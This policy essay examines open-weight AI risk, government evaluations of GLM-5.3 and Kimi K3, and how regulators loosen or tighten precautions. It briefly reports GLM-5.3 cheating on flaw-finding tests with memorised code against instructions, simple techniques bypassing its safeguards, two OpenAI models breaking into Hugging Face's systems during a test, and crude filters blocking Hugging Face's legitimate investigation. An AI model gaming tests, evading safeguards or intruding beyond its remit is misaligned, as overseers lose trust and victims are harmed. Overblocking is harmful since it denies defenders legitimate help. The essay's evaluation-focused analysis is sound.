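On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model at the time. President Trump took office the same day and revoked the executive order that had led to the NTIA's report. At the end of the month, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. OpenAI released gpt-oss that August.

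On 23 July the Trump administration's *AI Action Plan* told agencies to encourage open models. It argued that open models help start-ups and researchers, and that American ones could become a global standard. These are reasons to value open models more, but they are not evidence that the models are less dangerous. The plan also kept some of the monitoring that the NTIA had recommended by having the government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluate advanced models for national security risks.

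A week later Zuckerberg moved in the opposite direction. He wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In 2024 he had called open source the path forward, but he had also said in an interview that Meta would stop if a model's abilities changed so much that publishing it was irresponsible, so his new position was compatible with his old one. Safety may not have been the main reason for the shift, because Meta's latest open models had been poorly received that spring and it was spending heavily to catch up.

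The government and Meta had access to much the same public research on risk that July. Their opposite moves are hard to explain as responses to that research and fit their respective interests better.

### A harm the early debate underrated

While people argued about whether chatbots could help make viruses, others were already using open image models to create sexual images of children. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material, reported that users had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images on one dark-web forum in a month. Its analysts assessed about 11,000 of them and judged nearly 3,000 to be criminal. The foundation warned that offenders could run the software offline, where nobody could detect what they were making.

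Adults were targets too. In May 2025 Will Hawkins and colleagues at the University of Oxford reported finding nearly 35,000 downloadable image-model variants built to depict particular people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times, and 96 per cent of the variants depicted women.

These figures don't show how many of the images people would have made with other tools. But Kapoor and colleagues had asked that question in February 2024 and concluded that open image models added considerable risk. Even so, the argument over open weights stayed focused on language models and mass-casualty weapons. One likely reason is that the people most worried about AI were looking for catastrophes, while many supporters of openness saw the images as misuse of an ordinary tool, like Photoshop.

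British law against child sexual abuse images also made it harder to find out which models could produce them, because anyone who created such an image in a test risked committing a crime. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised testers check models for this ability.

People can misuse closed image models too. In January 2026, xAI restricted the image tools in its closed Grok chatbot after users made many sexualised pictures of real women and children. xAI should have acted sooner, but it could still act because it controlled the model. When Runway took down its copy of the open model Stable Diffusion 1.5 in August 2024, other copies stayed online.

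The abuse of image models refutes the general claim that open release adds nothing to what people could already do, but it is very weak evidence about whether a language model would help someone build a weapon.

### Official tests of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

By 2026 the argument had shifted to cyberattacks, and governments had begun to test individual models. In July, CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. CAISI's estimate of the model's hacking ability was close to AISI's.

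Later that month, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, before the planned release of its weights. It did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the leading closed models. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. In another test of 41 tasks, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the leading models averaged 20.

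The same assessment also contained worrying results, so a reader could in good faith find support in it for either side. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The two institutes described their results as preliminary and based their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability on a single benchmark.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and made it available through its own service, but held back the weights for about two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company presented the release as a benefit to defenders and offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, but acknowledged that it couldn't control what people did with the weights.

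The delay was a real change in practice and followed from what Z.ai had measured, but it was short. Before the testing was over, Z.ai announced roughly when it would release the weights, which suggests that it meant the two weeks mainly as time to prepare. A test can still help with preparation, but it can't inform the decision to release the model if that decision has already been made.

Several groups then tested the model. On 17 September CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity so far. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that the model's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

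The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on carrying out thirteen simulated cyberattacks. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an open model. It still trailed the leading models (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

Some of these abilities may be less impressive than the scores suggest. Irregular also tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that memorised code contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful attempts that Irregular reviewed. The model repeatedly reproduced memorised code even when the researchers told it not to. A critic of the alarm can reasonably discount results from such tests, but must do the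 same for closed models, because Irregular had seen them use memorised code too. The discount also doesn't explain the three completed attacks.

The DeepLearning.AI article on GLM-5.3 shows how quickly a reassuring result can go out of date. It suggested that the alarm might exceed the threat, citing the failure of a different model, Kimi K3, to achieve the most serious kind of break-in. When Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 on the same benchmark, the model built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts.

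AISI was more careful. In July it warned that its estimate of the gap between open and closed models couldn't predict whether open models would match the large advances closed models had made that spring. By December the open Kimi K3.1 Pro had caught up with a closed model from June, although AISI found that neither could complete its hardest simulation.

### The dispute over Anthropic's report

On 29 September Anthropic published its own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). It argued that Z.ai had significantly increased what malicious people could do, because GLM-5.3 had strong hacking abilities and weak safeguards. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past those safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques didn't work on Anthropic's protected models.

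Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells closed models, and the comparison made them look safer than a cheaper rival. That is a good reason to check the findings, and others' results support much of what Anthropic reported about the model's abilities. CAISI and Irregular both ranked the model first among open models, and Z.ai had itself published scores showing a large improvement. Concern about Chinese open models also extends beyond companies that sell closed ones. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from an American policy research centre, calls advanced Chinese AI systems a serious and growing threat to US security.

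Anthropic's claim about the consequences is harder to check. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, relays a warning from the news site The Decoder that the safeguard test ran no code. It measured how often the model complied with requests, not whether the attacks would have worked.

Fasano and colleagues also acknowledged that the model could help defenders. They described how Anthropic had given trusted defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, and how those defenders had used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. This is evidence that a head start is valuable, but also that models with these abilities are useful to defenders, including those without early access.

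Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, was one of those defenders. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke into its systems during an internal OpenAI test. When Hugging Face tried to investigate, the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2. ORF Middle East's *the hugging face hack* argues that nobody compiling a list of a few hundred approved organisations can anticipate who will be attacked next. That is a strong objection to relying on vetted access alone, although companies could partly address it by approving victims faster or making their filters less crude.

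The column *when guardrails go wrong* concludes from the same episode that open models make cyber defence easier, and says that some companies "falsely" call openness dangerous. The episode gives some support to the first claim, but the second is much too strong, because a model that helped one defender may also help many attackers. Hugging Face also has an interest in open models, just as Anthropic has in closed ones.

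The best-known reply to Anthropic came from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. In April, he had called the reaction to Claude Mythos "misguided open-weight fearmongering" in *Interconnects*. Blanco reports that on 6 October Lambert accepted that GLM-5.3 had reached the level people associated with Mythos. But more than a month after the weights came out, he saw little public evidence that anything had changed. He suspected that if Mythos itself had leaked, the world would have been more or less fine, with more incidents but no sudden leap. Most attacks publicly linked to AI involved closed models.

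Lambert's observation should count for something, but how much depends on how soon attacks would have come to light. Suppose there would be a 20 per cent chance of someone publicly tracing a major attack to GLM-5.3 within five weeks if the model were a serious danger, and a 1 per cent chance if it were not. The first figure is low because attackers need time to prepare and victims often don't know which model an attacker used. Five weeks without a publicly traced attack would then be 0.99/0.80, or about 1.24, times as probable if the model were not a serious danger. Someone who had put the probability of serious danger at 50 per cent should lower it to about 45 per cent.

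A year without a known attack would be much stronger evidence than five weeks. If the two chances of a known attack had risen to 80 and 5 per cent, the ratio would be 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, and the same person should go from 50 per cent to about 17. These figures are invented, but they show how both sides could misread the absence of known attacks. Five weeks without one gave little reason to relax, but someone who still gave that absence no weight after a year would be ignoring evidence.

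Lambert acknowledged that he had a lot to learn about cybersecurity and that the real answer would take years. His case had also changed, from arguing in April largely that people knew too little about open models' abilities and effects to arguing by October that the abilities had arrived without obvious harm. The change is legitimate if he says what level of harm would prove him wrong. Otherwise, it could be a way to keep his conclusion after his first argument for it failed.

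### Two hardened views

The people who think open models are too dangerous were right that users can remove safeguards, that nobody can recall the weights, and that open models would eventually reach the abilities that had worried people about closed ones. But some of them have been slow to learn from what has happened since. Developers have published models far more capable than Llama 2, and no publicly known biological attack has followed. Gopal and colleagues were writing about future models, so this doesn't refute them, but it should make people less confident about when the danger will arrive. Sutskever's prediction failed more clearly, because supporting open models was official American policy by 2025.

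This side has also been slow to account for what defenders lose. Anyone proposing to ban open weights needs to explain how organisations in Hugging Face's position would manage without them, and what the ban would prevent when comparable models are already available from companies in another country. ORF Middle East claims that American restrictions have moved the frontier of open models to China without reducing attacks. Nobody has shown how many attacks there would have been without the restrictions, but the shift to China is real and weakens the case for a ban in one country.

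The opposite view, that open models add nothing to the risk, began as a reasonable reading of the early evidence. RAND and OpenAI ran the first controlled trials of whether AI helps people plan biological attacks, and found no statistically significant benefit. People then extended that conclusion to models and harms that nobody had tested. It was already wrong about image models in 2023. By 2026, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it on computer-based biology problems, and open models could carry out some simulated cyberattacks from start to finish.

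Another version of this view is that open models can't add much because closed models are always ahead. But open models can still become more dangerous as closed ones improve, even if the gap stays the same.

Both views treat openness as a single thing, but the evidence differs by risk. It supports serious concern about some image models and growing concern about cyberattacks, and it is mixed on biological risks. Someone who favours open release in all these cases, or opposes it in all of them, has probably stopped examining the individual models.

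### Who changed position

Most of the main participants have moved at least once since 2023, so entrenchment isn't inevitable. Their reasons differ in quality.

| Who | Earlier position | Later position | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In 2023, regretted its earlier openness | Published gpt-oss in 2025 | Competition from open models, and tests suggesting little added risk |
| OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Helped lead the company when it published gpt-oss | In August 2026, warned about open models with leading cyber skills | More capable open models, and perhaps competition |
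| Meta | In 2024, called open source the path forward | In 2025, said it would choose carefully what to open | New safety concerns, and probably competition |
| US government | In 2024, monitored open models without restricting them | In 2025, encouraged them | Innovation and rivalry with China |
| Z.ai | Released GLM-5.2 with open weights in June 2026 | Held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August | The new model's scores on cyber tests |

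Brockman's warning doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss. OpenAI had found that gpt-oss was no better at hacking than its own closed o3, while GLM-5.3 was close to the best closed models of its day, so someone can consistently support the first release and oppose the second. But GLM-5.3 also competed with OpenAI's paid products.

The American government may change its position on open models again. Axios reported in August 2026 that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate them as they approached the abilities of closed models. If the policy does change, the reason will matter as much as the new policy. Özcan and colleagues argue that decisions about openness should not rest on "ideology, precedent, or commercial pressure". By that standard, Z.ai's short delay is the most encouraging change in the table, because a measurement of the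 model prompted it.

### Signs of a hardened judgement

A reader can look for several signs that a judgement has hardened in an article, a company's policy or their own thinking. None of them proves the judgement wrong, since people sometimes defend the right conclusion badly.

- **Every result supports the same conclusion.** If an attack shows that open models are dangerous, and a quiet year shows only that attackers are being patient, nothing could count against the view. The same is true of someone who treats a quiet year as proof of safety and an attack as proof that criminals would have managed anyway.
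- **The evidence is about older models.** A 2023 exercise with Llama 2 says little about a model from 2026, whether the writer wants to alarm people or reassure them. The July test of Kimi K3 was out of date as a guide to open models within about two months.
- **The standard of evidence depends on the result.** A critic may reject Anthropic's report because it was a simulation, then accept a simulation in which an open model did badly. It helps to imagine the same study with the opposite result.
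- **The claim changes but the conclusion doesn't.** "Open models can't do this" may become "they can, but it doesn't matter", just as "this model is too dangerous" may become "the next one will be". Ask whether the person has acknowledged the earlier mistake and said what would count against the new claim.
- **Motive replaces evidence.** Anthropic profits from closed models and Nvidia from widespread use of open ones. This is a reason to look for independent tests. It isn't a reason to ignore the tests once they exist.
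- **Only one kind of cost appears.** An argument for restriction that never mentions defenders, or an argument for openness that never mentions the people in abusive images, leaves out something its author could easily have found.
- **Nobody can say when the view last changed.** Open models have improved enormously since 2023. A person whose estimate of the danger is exactly the same as it was then may have been right all along, but should be able to explain which new results raised it and which lowered it.

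## Writing precautions that can be loosened or tightened

A government rule based on an early judgement stays in force until somebody changes it, even if the people who wrote it have since changed their minds. They can make later changes easier by writing the means of change into the rule from the start. At least six tools exist for this.

| Tool | What it does | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
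| Provisional status | Marks a measure as temporary until better evidence arrives | Companies find it harder to plan | Nobody says when "temporary" ends |
| Expiry date | Ends the measure on a set day unless somebody renews it | Repeated political fights | Lawmakers renew it out of habit, or let it lapse through neglect |
| Scheduled review | Obliges somebody to re-examine the measure by a set day | Staff and money | The day passes, or the review changes nothing |
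| Duty to gather evidence | Makes somebody pay for the missing studies | The studies themselves | The studies are too weak, or whoever runs them would rather not know |
| Adjustable threshold | Lets an agency change a number without a new law | Elected lawmakers lose some control | The agency never uses the power, or uses it to please a lobby |
| Adaptive pathway | Sets out later steps in advance, with a trigger for each | Planning and constant monitoring | The trigger fires too late to act on |

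Measures with expiry dates can be renewed out of habit, even though expiry dates look like the strictest of these options. Britain's Parliament brought back income tax in 1842 as a temporary measure. The tax still expires every April, and Parliament renews it every year.

With open weights, an accidental lapse in restrictions is the bigger worry. A regulator can restore a limit on a food additive a week after it lapses by mistake. But if a limit on publishing weights lapses even for a weekend, a developer can publish them, and restoring the limit won't retrieve the copies. An expiring restriction on open release should therefore be replaced by a milder restriction, or trigger a vote, before anyone may publish freely.

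Adaptive pathways come from flood planning. The planners of London's tidal defences drew up several sequences of works and can bring each step forward or postpone it depending on how fast the sea rises. They have to start building years before the water reaches the critical height, so the trigger for building has to be a lower level.

### How American rules on recombinant DNA loosened

Recombinant DNA is genetic material combined from different species, for example by putting a frog gene into a bacterium. In 1973 some of the scientists developing the technique began to worry that they might accidentally make a harmless microbe dangerous. In July 1974 a committee of leading researchers asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and recommended going ahead with most of the work under suitable safeguards. The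 National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned their recommendations into binding guidelines for its grant holders in June 1976.

Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes four levels of physical containment. The lowest, P1, was an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory. At the highest, P4, scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. The guidelines also called for bacteria that would struggle to survive outside a laboratory, and prohibited some experiments.

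Fredrickson, who was the NIH's director, writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the guidelines clearly needed revision within six months. He admits that the agency had included no procedure for revising them. They stayed almost unchanged for two and a half years while opponents of the research fought over process. One lawsuit even sought to stop a study designed to measure the risk.

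In that study, Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues put the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* K-12, the laboratory strain of bacteria that most researchers used. They reported in 1979 that mice did not catch the virus from eating the bacteria. Some injected forms of the combined DNA could infect mice, but much less efficiently than the virus itself.

By then the NIH had begun to loosen the guidelines, as Talbot and Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, both record.

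| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 1977 | Experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserted DNA could not turn it into a pathogen |
| December 1978 | The NIH lowered containment for many experiments, exempted those it judged least hazardous, and added a procedure for revision |
| January 1980 | It lowered containment for some K-12 experiments and stopped requiring many K-12 researchers to send it details of their work |
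| November 1980 | It lowered containment again and reduced the paperwork further |
| July 1981 | It exempted research with K-12, which about 80 per cent of all studies used |
| April 1982 | It simplified the rest but kept it mandatory for institutions with NIH funding, after some scientists had proposed a voluntary code |

Under the 1978 procedure, anyone could propose a change. The NIH published the proposal at least 30 days before its advisory committee debated it in public, and then a named official decided. Talbot counts a revision about every three months after that. Even before the 1981 exemption, the congressional Office of Technology Assessment estimated that scientists could do 80 to 85 per cent of experiments at the lowest containment levels, and that 97 per cent would not need the NIH's approval.

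New experiments explain only part of the early loosening. Some of it probably came from consulting experts on infections more fully. British volunteers had swallowed K-12 in studies published in 1975, and it had died out in their guts within days. But the NIH's advisory committee started without specialists in infectious disease or epidemiology. A charter amendment added some in April 1975, before the committee finished the first guidelines. Even so, Fredrickson thinks the guidelines suffered from too little advice from experts on infections, who knew better how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic.

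The system was also cheap. The NIH spent about $500,000 on it in fiscal year 1980 and employed six people full time, though more than 1,000 others around the country gave it some of their time.

It had two weaknesses that a rule about AI could easily repeat. The NIH both promoted the research and policed it. The NIH also gave up most of its central monitoring when it ended the last of the filing duty in November 1980, so it would have been slower to notice if the loosening had been a mistake. The Office of Technology Assessment knew of only three violations, none of them dangerous, but couldn't tell whether others had gone unreported. In 1983, Talbot wrote that ten years of work and millions of clones had produced no demonstrated hazard. A reporting duty takes little enough effort to keep for a few years after the restriction it supported has ended.

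### How European rules on modified crops did not

In June 1999 several European governments decided to block new approvals of genetically modified crops. *European Communities* (Howse and Horn, 2009) describes this as a political decision, meant to last until Europe had agreed on stricter rules. The precaution had a condition for ending it, but the condition concerned legislation, not evidence about the crops.

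Nobody formally adopted the moratorium, and the European Communities denied that it existed. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, whose panel issued its reports on 29 September 2006 (WTO 2006). The panel found that a general moratorium had operated from June 1999 to August 2003 and had caused undue delay (USTR, *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*). According to InforMEA, a group of five member states, the European Commission or both had held up the approvals.

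The panel treated the moratorium as a decision about procedure, so it ruled on the delay and did not decide whether the crops were safe. It also ruled against individual countries' bans on crops Europe had already approved, because the bans were not based on a risk assessment.

Approvals had resumed in 2004 under the stricter rules, and the ruling did little to change what European farmers grew. Since 2015, national governments have been able to ban cultivation of a crop the EU has approved. In 2024, the only modified crop farmers grew commercially in the EU was a maize approved in 1998.

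Gene editing then made the old law harder to defend. Breeders can now make small, targeted changes to a plant's own DNA, some of which could also have arisen through ordinary breeding. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants made with the new mutation techniques fell under the 2001 law on modified organisms. According to European Commission (2026), governments asked for a study in November 2019 and got it in April 2021. The Commission proposed a new law in July 2023, and Parliament and Council adopted it on 17 June 2026. It will apply from 17 July 2028, ten years after the ruling, and the old rules cover these plants until then.

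The new law divides the plants into two categories. The European Commission's *Implementation Strategy For Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* (2026) explains that Category 1 plants are equivalent to natural or conventionally bred ones and are exempt from the rules on genetically modified organisms once officials verify this. Category 2 plants have more complex changes and stay under those rules, with some relief. For example, regulators can tailor the risk assessment, and approvals have no expiry date after their first renewal. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) gives low-gluten wheat as an example of what breeders might produce.

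Before the relief on renewals, approvals expired after at most ten years, but oddly, the requirement to get one had no end date. Companies therefore had to keep defending their approvals, while nobody had to show that the requirement was still justified.

### What explains the difference

The crops were harder to judge than laboratory strains. Microbiologists can test whether one particular strain can cause disease, but a crop's effects depend on the plant, the wild relatives nearby and how farmers use it. Pollen, like published model weights, is also hard to retrieve once released. Some of Europe's extra caution was therefore reasonable. But these differences can't fully explain it, since American farmers began planting modified crops on a large scale in 1996.

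Evidence could also settle less of the European argument. Many opponents disliked corporate control of seeds, or simply wanted to choose what they ate after the mad cow crisis, and a feeding trial could not have resolved those concerns. Shoppers gained little from maize that resisted weedkiller, whereas the American rules restricted scientists who wanted to use the technique and constantly pressed for changes.

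The rules also differed in who could change them. The NIH's director could change the American rules after one committee had voted. The 2001 European law didn't let the Commission on its own exempt a technique, so a change needed a proposal, a majority in Parliament and a qualified majority of national governments.

The best evidence that procedure matters comes from a comparison within the American case. The same agency, regulating the same technique, barely changed its rules between June 1976 and December 1978, then changed them about every three months. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of procedure, because the evidence was also improving and Congress was losing interest in legislation. But the head of the agency blamed the early delay on the lack of a procedure for revising the rules, and he had no obvious motive to do so, since he was partly responsible for the omission.

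Revising precautions quickly isn't good in itself. If the K-12 strain of E. coli had proved dangerous, people would now cite the American case as a warning about scientists who regulated themselves.

### Two legal models for a provisional precaution

The WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, known as the SPS Agreement, contains the most developed legal test for a temporary precaution. Article 2 lets a country protect health but forbids it to keep a measure "without sufficient scientific evidence" (WTO, 2021). Article 5.7 sets out the exception, which *Dispute Settlement*, a training course from the UN trade body UNCTAD, divides into four conditions.

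1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The country bases the measure on the pertinent information it does have.
3. It seeks the additional information it needs for a more objective assessment of the risk.
4. It reviews the measure within a reasonable period of time.

Under the first condition, WTO judges treat evidence as insufficient when it doesn't allow an adequate risk assessment, not merely when scientists are unsure of the answer. The European countries that had banned approved crops lost on this point because Europe's own scientific committees had already assessed the crops. Evidence can become insufficient again if new findings cast enough doubt on what scientists had concluded.

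The fourth condition sets no fixed deadline for review, but a country can still breach it. Japan used to require separate pest tests for each variety of certain imported fruits. In 1999 the WTO's Appellate Body agreed that Japan had broken Article 5.7, partly because it had not reviewed the requirement in the four years or so since the agreement took effect, although the missing information would have been fairly easy to collect. It is less clear what should happen if a measure was justified when a country adopted it but the country then failed to research or review it. Lang (2008) thinks this gap could cause trouble for governments.

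In a communication of February 2000, the European Commission said that a precaution should be proportionate to the chosen level of protection, treat similar cases alike and be consistent with earlier measures. Officials should examine the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting, review the measure as science develops, and be able to say who must produce the missing evidence.

The two texts differ most on how long a precaution may last. Under the communication, officials may keep one for as long as the evidence is inconclusive and they consider the risk too high for society. Review depends more on scientific progress than on fixed dates. That is sensible if somebody is doing the research, but otherwise the evidence stays inconclusive and the precaution becomes permanent. This is why the communication's point about assigning responsibility matters so much.

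Neither text governs open-weight models, since the SPS Agreement doesn't cover software and the communication is only guidance. Legislators could still copy the four conditions almost word for word into a law on AI. The first would be easy to meet today, but the third and fourth would be harder for most existing restrictions and proposals to meet.

### How rarely regulators plan to change their minds

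McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for American regulators who both committed in advance to re-examine a rule and arranged for new evidence to be ready when they did. Of the 32 promising initiatives they found, five met both conditions.

More than half failed because nobody could confirm that the agency had carried out the plan, or because it had changed only minor paperwork. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. In a few other cases, the agency changed rules without studying their effects. Others studied the effects without changing the rules. For example, the agency responsible for road safety actively published studies of its past rules, but its staff didn't know of any rule that had changed as a result.

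| Programme that qualified | How it learns |
|---|---|
| Air quality standards | Outside scientists check a new review of the evidence, nominally every five years |
| Aircraft safety | An independent board investigates every civil aviation accident |
| Drug safety | Doctors report side effects after approval |
| Human nutrition guidelines | Academy panels reassess recommended amounts |
| Animal nutrition guidelines | Academy panels reassess requirements by species |

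The air quality programme was the most complete. Regulators first measured visible smoke, then turned to particles under 10 micrometres when studies linked smaller particles to illness, and later to those under 2.5. Congress funded ten years of research timed to inform the reviews. The agency tightened some standards and relaxed others. It also missed its five-year deadlines and began several reviews only after opponents sued.

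The share among all rules is probably much lower than five in 32, because McCray and colleagues searched informally and only among programmes that somebody had already described as revising rules. Their explanations for the low number are based on interviews and conjecture, but they are plausible. A rule that might soon change is harder to enforce, officials dislike looking weak, and re-examining old rules takes money from writing new ones. Even companies and campaigners who dislike a rule may prefer keeping it to fighting over it endlessly.

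Two of their findings bear directly on AI. The first is that in all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence work separately from those who decide whether to change the rule. The accident board became fully independent after a dispute over DC-10 cargo doors that failed in flight in 1974, when critics accused the aviation regulator of resisting the board's advice. The second is that people have little reason to pay for research on a decision once everyone regards it as final, and a firm review date gives them one.

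Interest in the approach has since spread to newer technologies. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) reports on a 2016 conference that considered it for self-driving cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine.

### Moving the thresholds in AI law

Two of the main laws on advanced AI define which models they cover by the amount of computing used in training. A fixed threshold of this kind goes out of date quickly. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. A model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2025 could then be matched in 2028 with about 4 × 10²⁴. The threshold could therefore miss capable models, while also covering more and more ordinary ones as companies spent more on computing.

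| | EU AI Act (2024) | California's SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning |
| Who can change it | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The state legislature |
| When somebody must look at it | No yearly deadline | By 1 January 2027, then every year |

A general-purpose model above the European threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, so its developer must assess and reduce that risk, even if it publishes the weights. Some correction is possible without changing the threshold. A developer can argue that its model doesn't deserve the label, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, including after a warning from its scientific panel.

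In California, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but legislators have to pass a bill before anything changes. The state could end up like the road safety agency, producing good annual reports while the rule stays the same. In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold within months, but it isn't required to review it every year. A better law would combine California's annual deadline with the Commission's power to make the change itself.

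### The order of June 2026

The American government showed in June 2026 how fast it could impose and lift a precaution. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company needed a licence before giving access to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

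About two weeks later, the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5, according to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Aaj TV, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and by 1 July Anthropic had restored access to Fable 5 worldwide. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a fragile truce.

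Acting before investigating can be right in an emergency, and this precaution was easy to undo because the models were closed. But it has serious gaps as a model for other precautions. The government never published the letter. Anthropic said the concern was ways to get around its safeguards, and that the weaknesses were minor and common to other companies' models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) urged the department to explain the threat and the steps that would remove it. According to S&P Global (2026), an official later told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that none had needed to.

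When the controls ended, Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) could not identify the fixes or assurances that had persuaded officials. Anthropic may have repaired a real flaw, or officials may have decided that the flaw had never been serious. Other developers can't learn from the episode without knowing which happened. The government had good reason to keep a working method of attack secret, but it could have published the conditions for lifting the order without describing the method.

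The same letter would have achieved much less against an open model.

### A sample rule for open release

The following rule applies these lessons to the risk that an open model might help novices make a biological weapon. It is written as a hypothetical British law, with AISI as the reviewer. The numbers are illustrative.

1. **Scope.** The rule covers a new model if, after an outside team has retrained it, it beats every open model available on 1 January 2027 on AISI's biology tests. Developers may publish other models freely.
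2. **Starting point.** A developer may publish a covered model's weights after offering it through its own service for 90 days and sending AISI the outside team's results.
3. **Trigger to loosen.** The 90-day wait ends if a laboratory trial, registered in advance, rules out a doubling of novices' success. The top of the 95 per cent interval must be below 2. The result applies only to models no more capable than the one in the trial.
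4. **Trigger to tighten.** Publication stops for twelve months if a controlled study, in a laboratory or at a computer, finds that a model at least doubles novices' success or accuracy, with the whole interval above 1. The result applies to that model and to any covered model that is more capable.
5. **Evidence.** Developers of covered models pay for a standing laboratory programme, which AISI directs. During a twelve-month stop, AISI must run a laboratory trial. The stop continues only if that trial also meets the trigger to tighten.
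6. **Reviewer.** AISI decides within 30 days whether a result meets a trigger and publishes its reasons. A minister then has 30 days to change the rule or explain in public why not. Publication waits in the meantime.
7. **Review and expiry.** AISI reviews the whole rule by 1 December 2027 and every year after that. The rule expires at the end of 2030 unless Parliament renews it, and ministers must put renewal to a vote six months earlier.

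The rule is deliberately easier to tighten than to loosen. To compensate, the tighter measure ends by itself unless better evidence supports it.

Active Site's laboratory trial is a good test case for reassuring evidence. Novices with AI completed the core tasks 0.79 times as often as those without, but the interval around that ratio ran up to 2.62, so the result would not end the wait. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so it could not show that a more capable model from 2027 was safe.

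A larger trial could meet the trigger. If 33 of 500 people succeeded with the internet alone and 35 of 500 with AI, the interval would run from about 0.67 to 1.68. But Active Site spent $1.9 million on a trial of 153 people, and at the same rate a trial of 1,000 would cost about $12 million. If nobody will pay for one, the trigger to loosen won't be met in practice, and the rule is much stricter than it looks. Whoever writes the rule could instead require a trial to rule out only a tripling, a condition that Active Site's result would have met. They should choose between the two conditions before they see the next result, by comparing the benefits lost by waiting with the harm that waiting might prevent.

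In an alarming 2026 study, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices without it, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This result meets the trigger to tighten, even though the study involved no laboratory work. If AISI confirmed that a covered model was at least as capable as the models in the study, its developer could not publish the weights for twelve months.

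AISI would then have a year to run the laboratory trial. Active Site's trial took more than a year, so AISI could meet this deadline only with a laboratory and staff already in place. If the trial were inconclusive, the stop would end and the 90-day wait would return. Someone who gives great weight to an irreversible disaster might want an inconclusive result to extend the stop. But conclusive trials are so expensive that this rule could easily turn a twelve-month stop into a permanent ban.

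The tests also expose two problems that better drafting can't fully solve. AISI sits inside the government department that promotes Britain's AI industry, much as the NIH promoted the research it policed, so Parliament might prefer a reviewer as independent as the American accident board. And a developer in another country could publish an equally capable model on the second day of the stop. AISI would have to report that immediately, because the stop would then protect far fewer people while burdening British developers and their users just as much.
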